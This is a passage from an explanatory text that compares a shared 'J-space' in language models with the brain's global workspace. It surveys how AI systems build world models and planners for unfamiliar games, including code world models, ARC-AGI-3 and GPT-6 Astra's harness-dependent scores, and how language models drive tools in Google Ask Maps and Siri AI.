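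| **Physical basis** | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Directions among the same units that carry all other information |
| **Activity over time** | Loops between brain areas sustain it | Each token passes through the layers once |
| **Memory** | Lasting memories of events | Earlier tokens remain available, but a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters |
| **Body** | A body in a particular place | None |

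The differences in timing and memory probably matter most for reusing information. A single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of steps, so the model has to write down intermediate results to reason for longer. The model also can't use a fact from one conversation in a later one unless someone or something saves it and supplies it again.

Global workspace theory describes separate modules that all receive the same information. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, writing in the same set of commentaries as Nanda, point out that nobody has shown that language models contain such modules. They accept that some representations in the model are unusually accessible, but they are less sure that these form one connected workspace. Some representations might be useful mainly for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other.

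The model's structure offers some evidence for a common mechanism. The blocks that process each token amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Attention heads move information from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that copy J-space content most strongly and faithfully, the share of trials in which the model could name a concept the researchers had injected into its J-space fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not cause such a drop. Butlin and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but inconclusive, because each head might carry only part of the J-space.

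### Whether someone has to design a shared format

Nobody at Anthropic designed the J-space. The company found it in a model that had been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce it.

Nanda explains why this might happen. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be useful. Many later processes may need "basketball", and many other players' names lead to the same concept. If the model always represents "basketball" in the same direction, all these processes can use it without each learning a different version. A shared direction has no such advantage for a fact that only one process reads, which would explain why the line count normally stays outside the J-space.

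The engineers who designed this type of network gave it a residual stream that every later layer can read, and training determined what the layers write there and in what form. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may develop a workspace independently because it is a good general solution for reusing intermediate results. So far, the evidence for this comes from brains and a few language models. These are not entirely independent examples, because the models were trained on text that people wrote.

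Training can produce a common format only if it adjusts the parts that write information together with the parts that read it. A car's fuel gauge and navigation program are usually not trained together, so their makers have to either agree on a format or add a language model that gets information from each through tool calls.

### What a shared database between apps would lack

If every app on a phone shared one database, the tax program in Dehaene's example could read the person's location, but it might still fill in the form incorrectly. The map stores coordinates, which some program has to convert into a street address. And if the person is doing their taxes in a café, the form needs their home address, but an entry labelled "location" doesn't distinguish where someone is from where they live.

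A shared database improves access, but access is only one of the four parts of a framework. A navigation program that can read the fuel level still can't act on it if it has no action for finding petrol stations within a given range. Changing "France" to "China" worked because the model already had ways to find a country's capital, language and continent, and only their input changed.

A database also stores everything without selecting what matters at the moment. A fuel warning in the brain's workspace can displace other thoughts and influence what the driver does next, but in a database it is one entry among thousands until a program looks for it. A separate problem is that a database does not monitor itself, so it will keep returning a meeting's old time unless the calendar updates the entry or another program checks whether it is still correct.

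Making everything readable also has disadvantages. Amazon had good reason to keep Alexa's skills apart, and many people wouldn't want every app to know where they are. A car maker could let the navigation program read the fuel level without letting it control the engine, but someone would have to set these permissions for each kind of information.

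## Building a new model and planner for an unfamiliar game

A shared store lets the parts of a system use information the system already has, but it does not contain the rules of an unfamiliar game. To play one, the system needs a new world model and a planner that can search that model. How hard these are to build depends on how much information the system gets about the game. Researchers have given systems formal rules, rules in ordinary language, or no rules and no goal.

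### Formal rules at the start of the match

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game only when the match begins. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reviews a yearly contest for such programs that began in 2005 and usually drew 10 to 15 entries. Many of its games were variants of familiar ones, such as draughts on a cylindrical board or nine simultaneous games of noughts and crosses. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, a program had 5 or 10 minutes to analyse the game, then one minute for each move.

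The rules are given in the Game Description Language (GDL), which represents a position as a list of facts and the rules as logical statements about those facts.

| Keyword | What it defines | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| role | The players | White and black |
| init | The starting position | Nine blank cells, with white to move |
| legal | The permitted moves | Marking a blank cell on one's own turn |
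| next | The position after a move | The new mark appears and the turn passes |
| terminal | When the game ends | Someone has a line of three, or no cell is blank |
| goal | Each player's result, from 0 to 100 | 100 for a win, 50 for a draw, 0 for a loss |

The rules of noughts and crosses take fewer than 50 lines, and those of chess may take several hundred. A general game player can derive the legal moves and their consequences from these lines, so it can start searching at once. If two chess players agree that a stalemated player loses, someone edits the lines that set the value of stalemate, and the program needs no retraining. This is a grade-three change for Deep Blue or AlphaZero, but it is ordinary input for a general game player, because the designers made the rules part of the input.

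The rules alone don't show which positions are good. Early entrants relied on rules of thumb that apply to many games, such as leaving the opponent few moves. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, used the preparation time to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each one. In the last game of the 2006 contest, it gave a lot of weight to limiting its opponent's moves. The game was a version of draughts with forced moves, and the best way Cluneplayer found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually for nothing.

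Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses, made these programs much stronger. Their version plays many partly random games from a position to the end and averages the results, so it requires no prior knowledge of what makes a position good. CadiaPlayer used it to win the contest in 2007, 2008 and 2012. Genesereth and Björnsson report that a person won the first exhibition match against the winning program, but the programs won every later match up to 2012.

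People still had to write a complete formal description of every game, including what each outcome was worth. The original GDL could describe only games without chance or hidden information. Thielscher set out to remove that limitation in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*. The contest ended in 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025), which also describes newer languages such as Ludii, with its large database of mostly board games. In 2013 the technology was not yet widely used outside the field, probably in part because few everyday tasks come with a complete set of formal rules.

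### Rules in ordinary language

A language model can take over the work of formalising the rules. In Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn written rules into a program they call a code world model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software plays five games with random moves and records the positions, legal moves and rewards.
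2. Gemini reads the rules and the recordings, then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the position after a move, recognise the end of the game and return the reward.
3. The software turns the recordings into tests. One test might check whether the code, given a recorded position and move, produces the position that actually followed. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code, with a limit of 500 attempts.
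4. A standard Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

During the third step, the software keeps several versions of the code. It mostly has Gemini revise versions that already pass many tests or have seldom been revised.

Card games need an extra function because a player can't see the whole position. Gemini writes code that proposes hidden events, such as a particular deal, that would explain what the player has seen. The tests check whether those events would have produced the same observations.

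The researchers tried ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them in training. The code world model played against several opponents, including Gemini choosing its own moves and the same kind of planner using the game's true code. For games that end in a win, loss or draw, the table shows how many of 100 matches the code world model won when moving first and second.

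| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, Gemini's forfeits | Wins against the planner with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 8 and 7 |
| Connect Four | 100 and 100 | 2 and 1 | 69 and 28 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 and 0, the rest draws | None | None, all draws |
| Noughts and crosses on a larger board (new) | 89 and 93 | None | 88 and 37 |
| A chess variant (new) | 100 and 100 | 92 and 97 | 18 and 49 |
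| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 91 and 75 | 16 and 0 | 6 and 11, mostly draws |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 35 and 33 | 16 and 0 | 20 and 31 |

The researchers report that the method beat or matched Gemini in all but one of the ten games, Hand of war. Many of the wins were forfeits, though, because Gemini lost whenever it tried an illegal move, and the software didn't tell it which moves were legal. Repeatedly breaking the rules is a real weakness, but Gemini's forfeits in backgammon don't show that the planner chose better moves. Connect Four and the larger noughts and crosses are better evidence, because Gemini played nearly all those games to the end and still lost most of them.

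Gemini and the code world model both did badly at gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 attempts, the model's code passed only about 78% of the tests on how the game proceeds. Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its games against the code world model, and the code world model forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true code.

The people running the experiment supplied the rules, the list of functions to write and the planner. For the hidden-information games, the recordings included the hidden cards. In a stricter version without that help, the code was less accurate, but its results against Gemini did not get much worse overall.

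The method also needed a leading model and repeated revision. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to write such programs. Training improved its code, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

### Accurate code that loses games

Lehrach and colleagues describe their planner and the one with the true code as about equally good. Their backgammon results don't fit that description, because the code world model lost 92 matches when moving first and 93 when moving second, even though its code had correctly predicted 99.93% of the moves in a separate test.

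*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) showed how a tiny share of errors can decide games, though it didn't examine backgammon. It used DeepMind's chess variant with one added rule. If neither side has captured the enemy general after 100 combined moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent ones.

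A program that lacked the rule could pass every test, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions its own planner visited. But it scored 40.4% against an opponent that had the rule, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the rule, the score was 49.5%.

The tests missed the error because they came from random games, which seldom last long enough for the rule to matter. If a rule decides a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* test games all miss it is

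(1 − *r*)ᴺ

If *r* is 2.5%, 40 test games have about a 36% chance of missing the rule, and 200 games have less than a 1% chance. But 200 games would miss a rule that decides one random game in 10,000 about 98% of the time. Aguilar Martín multiplies the chance of missing a rule by the loss in playing strength to estimate the expected harm. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is similar, since the mistake persisted in positions its practice games rarely reached.

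The main comparison used a handwritten program without the rule, but programs written by a language model showed the same weakness. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a rule set that omitted the rule. For ten of them, the rule decided at least one test game, and none of those ten passed. Nine of the other ten passed, but they scored only 34.5% against the opponent that had the rule.

More examples didn't solve the problem. The language models translated the rules they received into code but never inferred the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. When GPT-5.4-mini received the complete rules, all 20 of its programs passed and played almost as well as the true game code.

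Another remedy is to test the positions that good players reach. In a small hidden-information game built for the purpose, 2,000 random games failed to expose a faulty program, but replacing one of them with a game by a trusted player exposed it. This remedy requires a trusted player, which may not exist for an unfamiliar game.

The problem didn't appear in small games with complete rules, where programs that passed the tests were also correct in the positions the planner searched. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 positions that can occur in noughts and crosses and found no error that could affect play.

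### Working out the rules by playing

Some systems receive no rules at all. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a small language model began with only a list of possible actions. After playing, it wrote down its guesses at the rules and the strategies that seemed to work, then used these notes in later games. Its success rate reached 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 54% in Minesweeper. An untrained model given the true rules of Minesweeper won only 26% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of the notes, because training also changed the note-taking model's parameters. However, a version trained without written rules hardly improved.

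Video games are harder to turn into code than board games. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of four Atari games from recorded play. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze of ladders, ropes and moving skulls, the simulator predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead in 48.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. The language model also received a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout, so it didn't have to discover everything from the recordings.

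In all of these games, the system received a reward or a description of its aim. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, withholds these too. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, whose definition of generalisation discounts anything a developer foresaw. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 original games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid.

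The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. In one game, players have to discover for themselves that rewinding creates a ghost that repeats their earlier path, and that they need ghosts to hold switches open. A model's instructions include "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but not what counts as winning.

If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 1. Taking 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and running code don't lower the score.

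ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first attempt, so a typical person would probably not finish every game. At release, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on 55 private games with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to a game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

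| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

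The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings. At the "max" setting, the provider's harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. With that harness and setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level.

Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

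### Notes, simulators and solvers

Astra made its own shorthand for each game. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed which spot on the screen operated which mechanism, or gave a sequence of lengths to extend and retract. Together, the notes formed a compact world model that Astra could use to plan.

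ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find routes. It then wrote combat_solver.py to handle fighting and patrol_solver.py to predict how patrols would move. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared the predictions with what happened in the game.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records every action and screen in a log, which the model can search with code. Its instructions, about 30 lines long, don't require the model to build a simulator, but models often build one anyway. In a game where each key moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote code to simulate how the blocks move. It then ran a breadth-first search, which works like Dijkstra's algorithm with every edge weight set to 1, and found routes of more than 50 actions. It completed the game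 perfectly in all five runs, while the same model without the log averaged 34.2%.

When later levels added a switch, GPT-5.5 added a variable for it to the simulator. The system made this grade-three change without a programmer's help, whereas an engineer had to make a similar change for the seasick traveller by doubling the road map.

Each finished program still works only for the game it was written for. A solver for mazes with guards is as useless in the game with ghosts as a route planner is. The flexibility comes from the general-purpose model, which can write another program when the game changes. The engineer who copied the road network to find villages cut off by a flood did the model's job by hand.

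These agents also test their code differently from how Lehrach and colleagues did. Anthropic's Fable 5, also using PRO-LONG, wrote a script that replayed every action in its log and compared the simulator's predictions with the recorded screens. The log comes from the agent's attempts to win, so it is more likely than random play to include the positions that matter, but it can't reveal a rule that the agent has never triggered.

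Much smaller models can also work this way. The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's contest for open-source systems. It ran a 27-billion-parameter model that wrote Python for each game. Its makers found that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its provider's harness.

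### How much of the score came from memory

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the jump to 99.9% to the software around Astra. That reasonably explains the difference between the two scores, but not the whole score. According to ARC Prize, the provider's harness preserves what Astra has already worked out and supplies no strategies for the games. Astra had to discover the rules with either harness, and with the standard one it apparently lost much of what it had discovered.

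OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A player choosing what to write down doesn't yet know which details will matter. Astra might note only that a switch opened a door, then later need to know where a ghost was standing at the time. MYCIN's rules had a similar gap because they held only the experts' conclusions.

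Fox and colleagues' experiments separate some of the possible causes. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Limiting the model to about a quarter as much text at a time did not hurt its score as long as it had the log. What it could look up therefore mattered more than how much it could keep in view. But a complete record was little help without a good way to search it:

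| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Only read it | 23.1% |
| Also search for patterns of text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

Nobody has measured Astra's gain in the same detail. The provider's harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra gained most from remembering past screens, keeping its theories about the rules or continuing an unfinished plan. More memory also partly replaced reasoning during each move. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", while its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

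ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the standard harness because that harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and because it believes a future system as general as a person should manage with its own notes. But people taking the test could remember things they hadn't written down, so the provider's harness is arguably closer to human conditions.

### Limits of the games and the cost of playing

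ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have a tightly bounded format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every goal is closed, meaning that the game defines exactly when the player has won. Nothing in the games changes until the model acts. A player who guesses the goal correctly moves to the next level, which confirms the guess, whereas the parent who wants a chess program to lose without a child noticing can't give the program that kind of confirmation.

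NetHack, a dungeon game with random layouts and permanent death, lacks some of these conveniences. A single game can take more than 10,000 actions. Astra's best of five published games scored 20.6%, which is the estimated chance that a human player who got that far would win. Astra had no tools and saw only the last 16 observations, so poor memory may also explain part of this result. When GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG kept its log through a series of five games, its best score in each series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log.

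The published results also don't establish how unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 was to Astra. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, and the official test excludes harnesses designed for the benchmark. In early trials, one such harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. But training can also prepare a model for the test. The benchmark's designers believe that developers' training data covered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 densely, whether by accident or on purpose. If the same happened with games like those in ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score would be weaker evidence of how it handles situations its developers had not foreseen.

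Playing without being given the rules is also expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. PRO-LONG with Fable 5 cost about $1,500 for one run through the 25 public games, including $298 for a single difficult game. By contrast, all the language-model calls in Aguilar Martín's study of written rules cost about $2. The games and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a system given written rules can skip most of the exploration.

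Some of the work comes from starting over. Fox and colleagues gave the agent a fresh session and an empty workspace for every ARC-AGI-3 game, as the benchmark's standard conditions require, so it could not reuse a maze solver it had written for an earlier game. Outside a test, an agent could keep and adapt its old programs, but it would have to recognise when a new problem resembled one it had already solved.

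## Language models that direct route planners and phone apps

GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route finder for a maze with guards. An ordinary drive doesn't require a new program, because a language model can get the route from one of the fast route planners that already exist. Google's Ask Maps and Apple's Siri AI, both released in 2026, connect a language model to map data and phone apps.

### How a tool call works

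A language model produces text, so on its own it can't look up a café's opening hours or start a countdown. With a tool call, the model writes a structured request and the software around it runs the program. This takes five steps:

1. The software gives the model a description of each available tool, including its name, what it does and which parameters it accepts. A route planner's parameters might be a start, a destination, walking or driving, and yes-or-no settings for avoiding tolls and highways.
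2. The model reads these descriptions along with the user's words and writes a request that names one tool and fills in its parameters. The request is usually in JSON, a standard format that other programs can read.
3. The software checks that the request has the right form and that the user has permitted it, then runs the tool.
4. The result comes back as text, which the software adds to the model's input.
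5. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or answers the user.

In one of Google's examples for Ask Maps, a person whose phone is low on battery wants to charge it without a long wait in line for coffee. The tools and places in this table are made up, but they show how the steps could fit together.

| The model's request | Text that comes back |
|---|---|
| Find places within 800 metres that have sockets and are open now | Corner Café, 200 m; City Library, 450 m; Park Hotel, 700 m |
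| Get details and recent reviews for all three | Café: a few sockets, long queues in the afternoon. Library: sockets at every desk, closes at 18:00. Hotel: sockets for guests only |
| Get the current time | 17:10 |
| Get the walking time to City Library | 6 minutes |

The model can recommend the library, which will stay open for 44 minutes after the person arrives. The route planner has no information about sockets or queues, and the place search doesn't compute routes. No programmer had to write a command for finding a socket without a queue, because the model combined the tools after reading the request.

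The model also needs facts that someone may not have given it. If the battery is at 1%, the café might be the better choice despite the queue, since the phone could die on the way to the library. Unless a tool reports the battery level, the model can only ask or guess, even though the phone shows it at the top of the screen.

The same cycle can handle requests that the older components could not. For "wake me an hour before my first meeting", the model reads 9:30 from the calendar, subtracts an hour and sends 8:30 to the clock app. For two friends choosing among three cafés, it requests six journey times and picks the café where both friends will have arrived soonest. If the meeting moves, however, the alarm stays at 8:30 unless something prompts the model to check the calendar again.

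Each extra step gives the model another chance to pick the wrong tool, enter the wrong value or misread a result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes six steps correctly about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). In practice, it can often recover when a tool returns an error message. A plausible wrong value is more dangerous because the route planner will compute a route to the wrong town without returning an error.

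### Google's Ask Maps

Google began offering Ask Maps in the United States and India on 12 March 2026. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) describes it as combining Google's map with its Gemini language models. Ask Maps draws on information about more than 300 million places, including reviews from a community of over 500 million contributors. People can ask whether a public tennis court has lights on tonight, or ask for stops along a drive to the Grand Canyon. They can then book a table or start navigation with a few taps.

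Ask Maps also uses places that a person has searched for or saved. In one of Google's examples, friends are coming from Midtown East to meet the user, who wants a cosy place with a table for four at seven. The app has a record that the user likes vegan restaurants, so it suggests convenient places midway that have vegan options. This is close to the meeting problem that a route planner can't solve by itself. But the example doesn't define "midway", and the choice of restaurant can depend on whether it means the place where the last person arrives soonest, the place with the lowest total travel time or a spot near the middle of the map.

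Google's announcement also leaves out how Gemini connects to the route planner and how the app estimates the queue for coffee. Gemini may call the planner much as in the table above, or Google may have built a closer connection that lets Gemini influence the edge weights.

Google Maps also uses Gemini to analyse street-level and aerial photographs so that the navigation display can show landmarks and the strips that divide roads. A general-purpose model can therefore add facts to a map before anyone asks for a route. If Gemini also labelled cobbled streets in these photographs, engineers could use the labels to set edge weights, and the driver with the wedding cake would benefit without a language model running during the trip. The announcement describes the photographs only as a source for the display.

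### Siri AI and the actions apps expose

In a joint statement in January 2026, Google and Apple announced that Apple's next language models would be based on Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple presented Siri AI in June (Apple, 2026) and released it to the public in September as a beta feature of iOS 27. Apple says it built five models in collaboration with Google. Two of them run on Apple's devices. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The most capable model runs on servers in Google's cloud and handles the most demanding requests, including those that require it to use tools as an agent. In its account of the training, Apple doesn't specify what the models took from Gemini.

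Three other parts connect the models to the phone. The Spotlight index stores searchable content from apps, such as messages and emails. The app toolbox identifies app features that could serve a request, and the system orchestrator coordinates the work. Apple describes these roles only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the orchestrator divides a request among models and apps.

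Apps make their actions available through App Intents, a framework Apple had already used with the older Siri. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) follows a request through an example app called UnicornChat. A user asks Siri to message Glow, one of the app's characters, for film recommendations. Siri matches "Glow" to a contact, fills in the recipient and the text, and runs the app's action for sending messages. The developer has to write the code that sends the message, but not code that interprets the request.

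This still resembles an intent with slots. The main change is how the system gets from a sentence to the intent. Apple engineers told developers that commands previously had to have a very specific form, but that a large language model now processes the user's words and picks the action (Apple, 2026).

Developers can also have their apps share content in standard forms. UnicornChat can export its contacts as a "person" type that other apps recognise, so "call this contact" works even though UnicornChat can't make calls. *WWDC26 Sessions* (Cassinelli, 2026) describes how a travel app can export a landmark in a form that Apple Maps accepts for directions. This is close to the clipboard that Dehaene imagined, although each developer has to label the content, and Apple decides which standard types exist.

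The list of actions is limited too. To connect an action to Siri AI, a developer has to use one of Apple's predefined schemas, which are templates for tasks such as sending a message or creating a calendar event. At the session with Apple's engineers, the developer of a time-tracking app said that the timer and calendar schemas didn't quite fit. *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* (zulfishah, 2026) describes the same problem with an action that adds a tag to a contact. Such apps can use general schemas for searching and opening content, or register a fixed phrase that triggers an action, but neither option gives Siri AI full use of an action that Apple didn't foresee.

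Another developer asked why Apple doesn't let apps describe their actions in ordinary text, as tools for Claude and GPT models can, since this would be more flexible. The assistant would then be limited to what each app's developer chose to offer instead of what is on Apple's list. Apple would also lose some advantages of a fixed list, because it couldn't test the model in advance on every kind of action an app might describe.

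### What reviewers found

David Pogue, a technology writer, gave the new Siri 125 requests in the week of its release. One asked for his driving licence number, and another asked what other people were waiting for him to do. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, quotes Pogue calling it "a life changer" and agrees that it works well, though not perfectly. Snell reports surprising successes and a few failures, which suggested that Siri needed to connect to more apps, including Health.

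*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) logs 24 hours of ordinary use. Siri found a flight time, a hotel loyalty number and, from old photographs, the name of a barbecue restaurant. When Pogue asked how long the drive from home to Providence would take with a stop in Middletown, Siri gave 3 hours 9 minutes for the first part and 1 hour 47 minutes for the second, and correctly added them to get 4 hours 56 minutes. An older assistant would have needed a command for a trip with a stop.

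Later that day, Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri directed Pogue to a vending machine 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. The distance may have been right, but Pogue wanted food that was accessible. It is unclear from the log whether the map data omitted that the building was closed to the public or Siri failed to check. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better model couldn't make up for missing map data.

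Reviews by people who rely on Siri for short commands were more mixed. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, October 2026) reported that Siri AI could find an old donation in an email and in a completed reminder within a second or two. But a command to open the garage door, which used to take a few seconds, now took 5 to 10 seconds just to reach the home-control software. Siri usually sent Telegram messages when asked, but sometimes replied that it couldn't. *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (Heer, 2026) also praised the new Siri but complained that pausing audio took several seconds.

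Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collected complaints from online forums. One user asked Siri for the remaining items on a shopping list, got home to find that it had left some out, and got the same incomplete answer each time they asked again. Others couldn't get Siri to turn on their lights. People who complain online aren't a representative sample, and neither are technology writers. Still, the complaints show that a system that can search years of email can still fail at the easier task of reading out a list.

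In 2018, Nick Heer repeated some requests from an old demonstration of Siri, including one for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office". The office part had always confused the older Siri, but the first test version of Siri AI handled it flawlessly, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*.

### A motorway entrance in place of a missing setting

In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Federico Viticci describes planning a route with Siri during a month with a test version of iOS 27. Google Maps had sent him along narrow mountain roads on a drive from Rome to Gaeta, and Apple Maps suggested the same roads for the return trip. He told Siri that the route crossed too many mountains and asked whether going a little further south would lead to another motorway entrance. Siri suggested joining the motorway at Cassino, or further south at Capua,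 and produced a multi-stage route that opened in Maps. Viticci took the Cassino entrance and found the trip more comfortable.

This worked without a setting for mountains. Adding an intermediate stop makes the planner find the best route to Cassino and then the best route from Cassino to Rome, even if the whole trip isn't the fastest. A language model with some geographical knowledge can therefore get routes that the planner would never produce by itself. But the method requires a suitable stop, and Viticci had supplied most of the idea. Siri needed only one useful place on the route, whereas an engineer who forces a scenic route by setting its weights to zero must already know the whole route.

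*iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) lists "avoid highways" and "avoid tolls" as new options for Maps in Shortcuts, Apple's app for combining actions. Suppose a model can use only these two settings, and the driver with the wedding cake asks for smooth roads. The model can interpret the request and explain why cobbles are bad for a cake, but neither setting takes road surface into account, and avoiding highways could make the trip rougher.

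The model could ask for several routes and compare them. Suppose the planner returns its three fastest, and the model finds surface data elsewhere:

| Route | Time | Cobbles | Returned by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 4 km | Yes |
| B | 22 minutes | 3 km | Yes |
| C | 23 minutes | 2 km | Yes |
| D | 26 minutes | None | No |

The model can recommend C, which is better than the planner's first choice, but not D, because the planner doesn't return D. Since the model compares complete routes, it can apply conditions that no sum of edge weights can express, such as keeping main roads to a minimum on a trip of at most 35 minutes, provided that the planner returns a suitable route.

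A model that can write and run code could also build its own route planner. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, records the surface of many roads. The model could download the local network, add a penalty for each cobbled stretch and run Dijkstra's algorithm with the new weights. It would then have made a grade-three change without a human programmer, as GPT-5.5 did when it added a variable for a switch to its game simulator. The original route planner would remain unchanged, and the new one would lack the original's live traffic data unless the model could get that too.

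Permissions are a different kind of limit. One Siri user, podfeet, often asks it during walks for a reminder to look something up at home. Siri usually creates the reminder, but sometimes requires podfeet to unlock the phone first, despite the unlocked watch on podfeet's wrist. Better language understanding wouldn't remove that requirement, which exists partly because someone who finds a lost phone shouldn't be able to have its messages read aloud. Apple's rules also stop one app from running another's actions directly, so the request has to go through the system. Content that an app adds to the index is available to the system but not to other apps.

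The model sometimes seems to lack accurate information about its own limits. In Viticci's test, Siri asked for confirmation before copying a screenshot to the clipboard, then replied that it couldn't. It also failed when asked to find the latest screenshot and put a frame around it, because that required two actions in sequence. These results come from a test version in July, and Siri improved before its release. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a report that Apple had postponed an earlier version of the personalised Siri because it worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

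### Benchmarks for map and phone agents

Reviewers choose their own requests, so their results are hard to compare. *MapEval* (2025) gives every model the same 700 multiple-choice questions about places in 180 cities and 54 countries. In one part, a model has to call map services. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best there, scoring 16% higher than GPT-4o and 21% higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although all three had similar access to the map services. Across the whole benchmark, every model scored on average more than 20% below people. These models are now old, but the differences between them show that the language model matters as well as the tools.

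Phone benchmarks usually test agents that tap and type on the screen as a person would. AndroidWorld, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, contains 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. Their best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. By September 2025, ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 had reached 73.3%.

*MobileWorld* (December 2025) made the tasks harder. Of its 201 tasks, 62% involve more than one app, compared with under 10% in AndroidWorld. The best system built from several cooperating parts completed 51.7%, while the best single model that turned screen images directly into actions completed 20.9%. Moving information between apps was therefore still a common difficulty in late 2025, before the models behind Siri AI existed.

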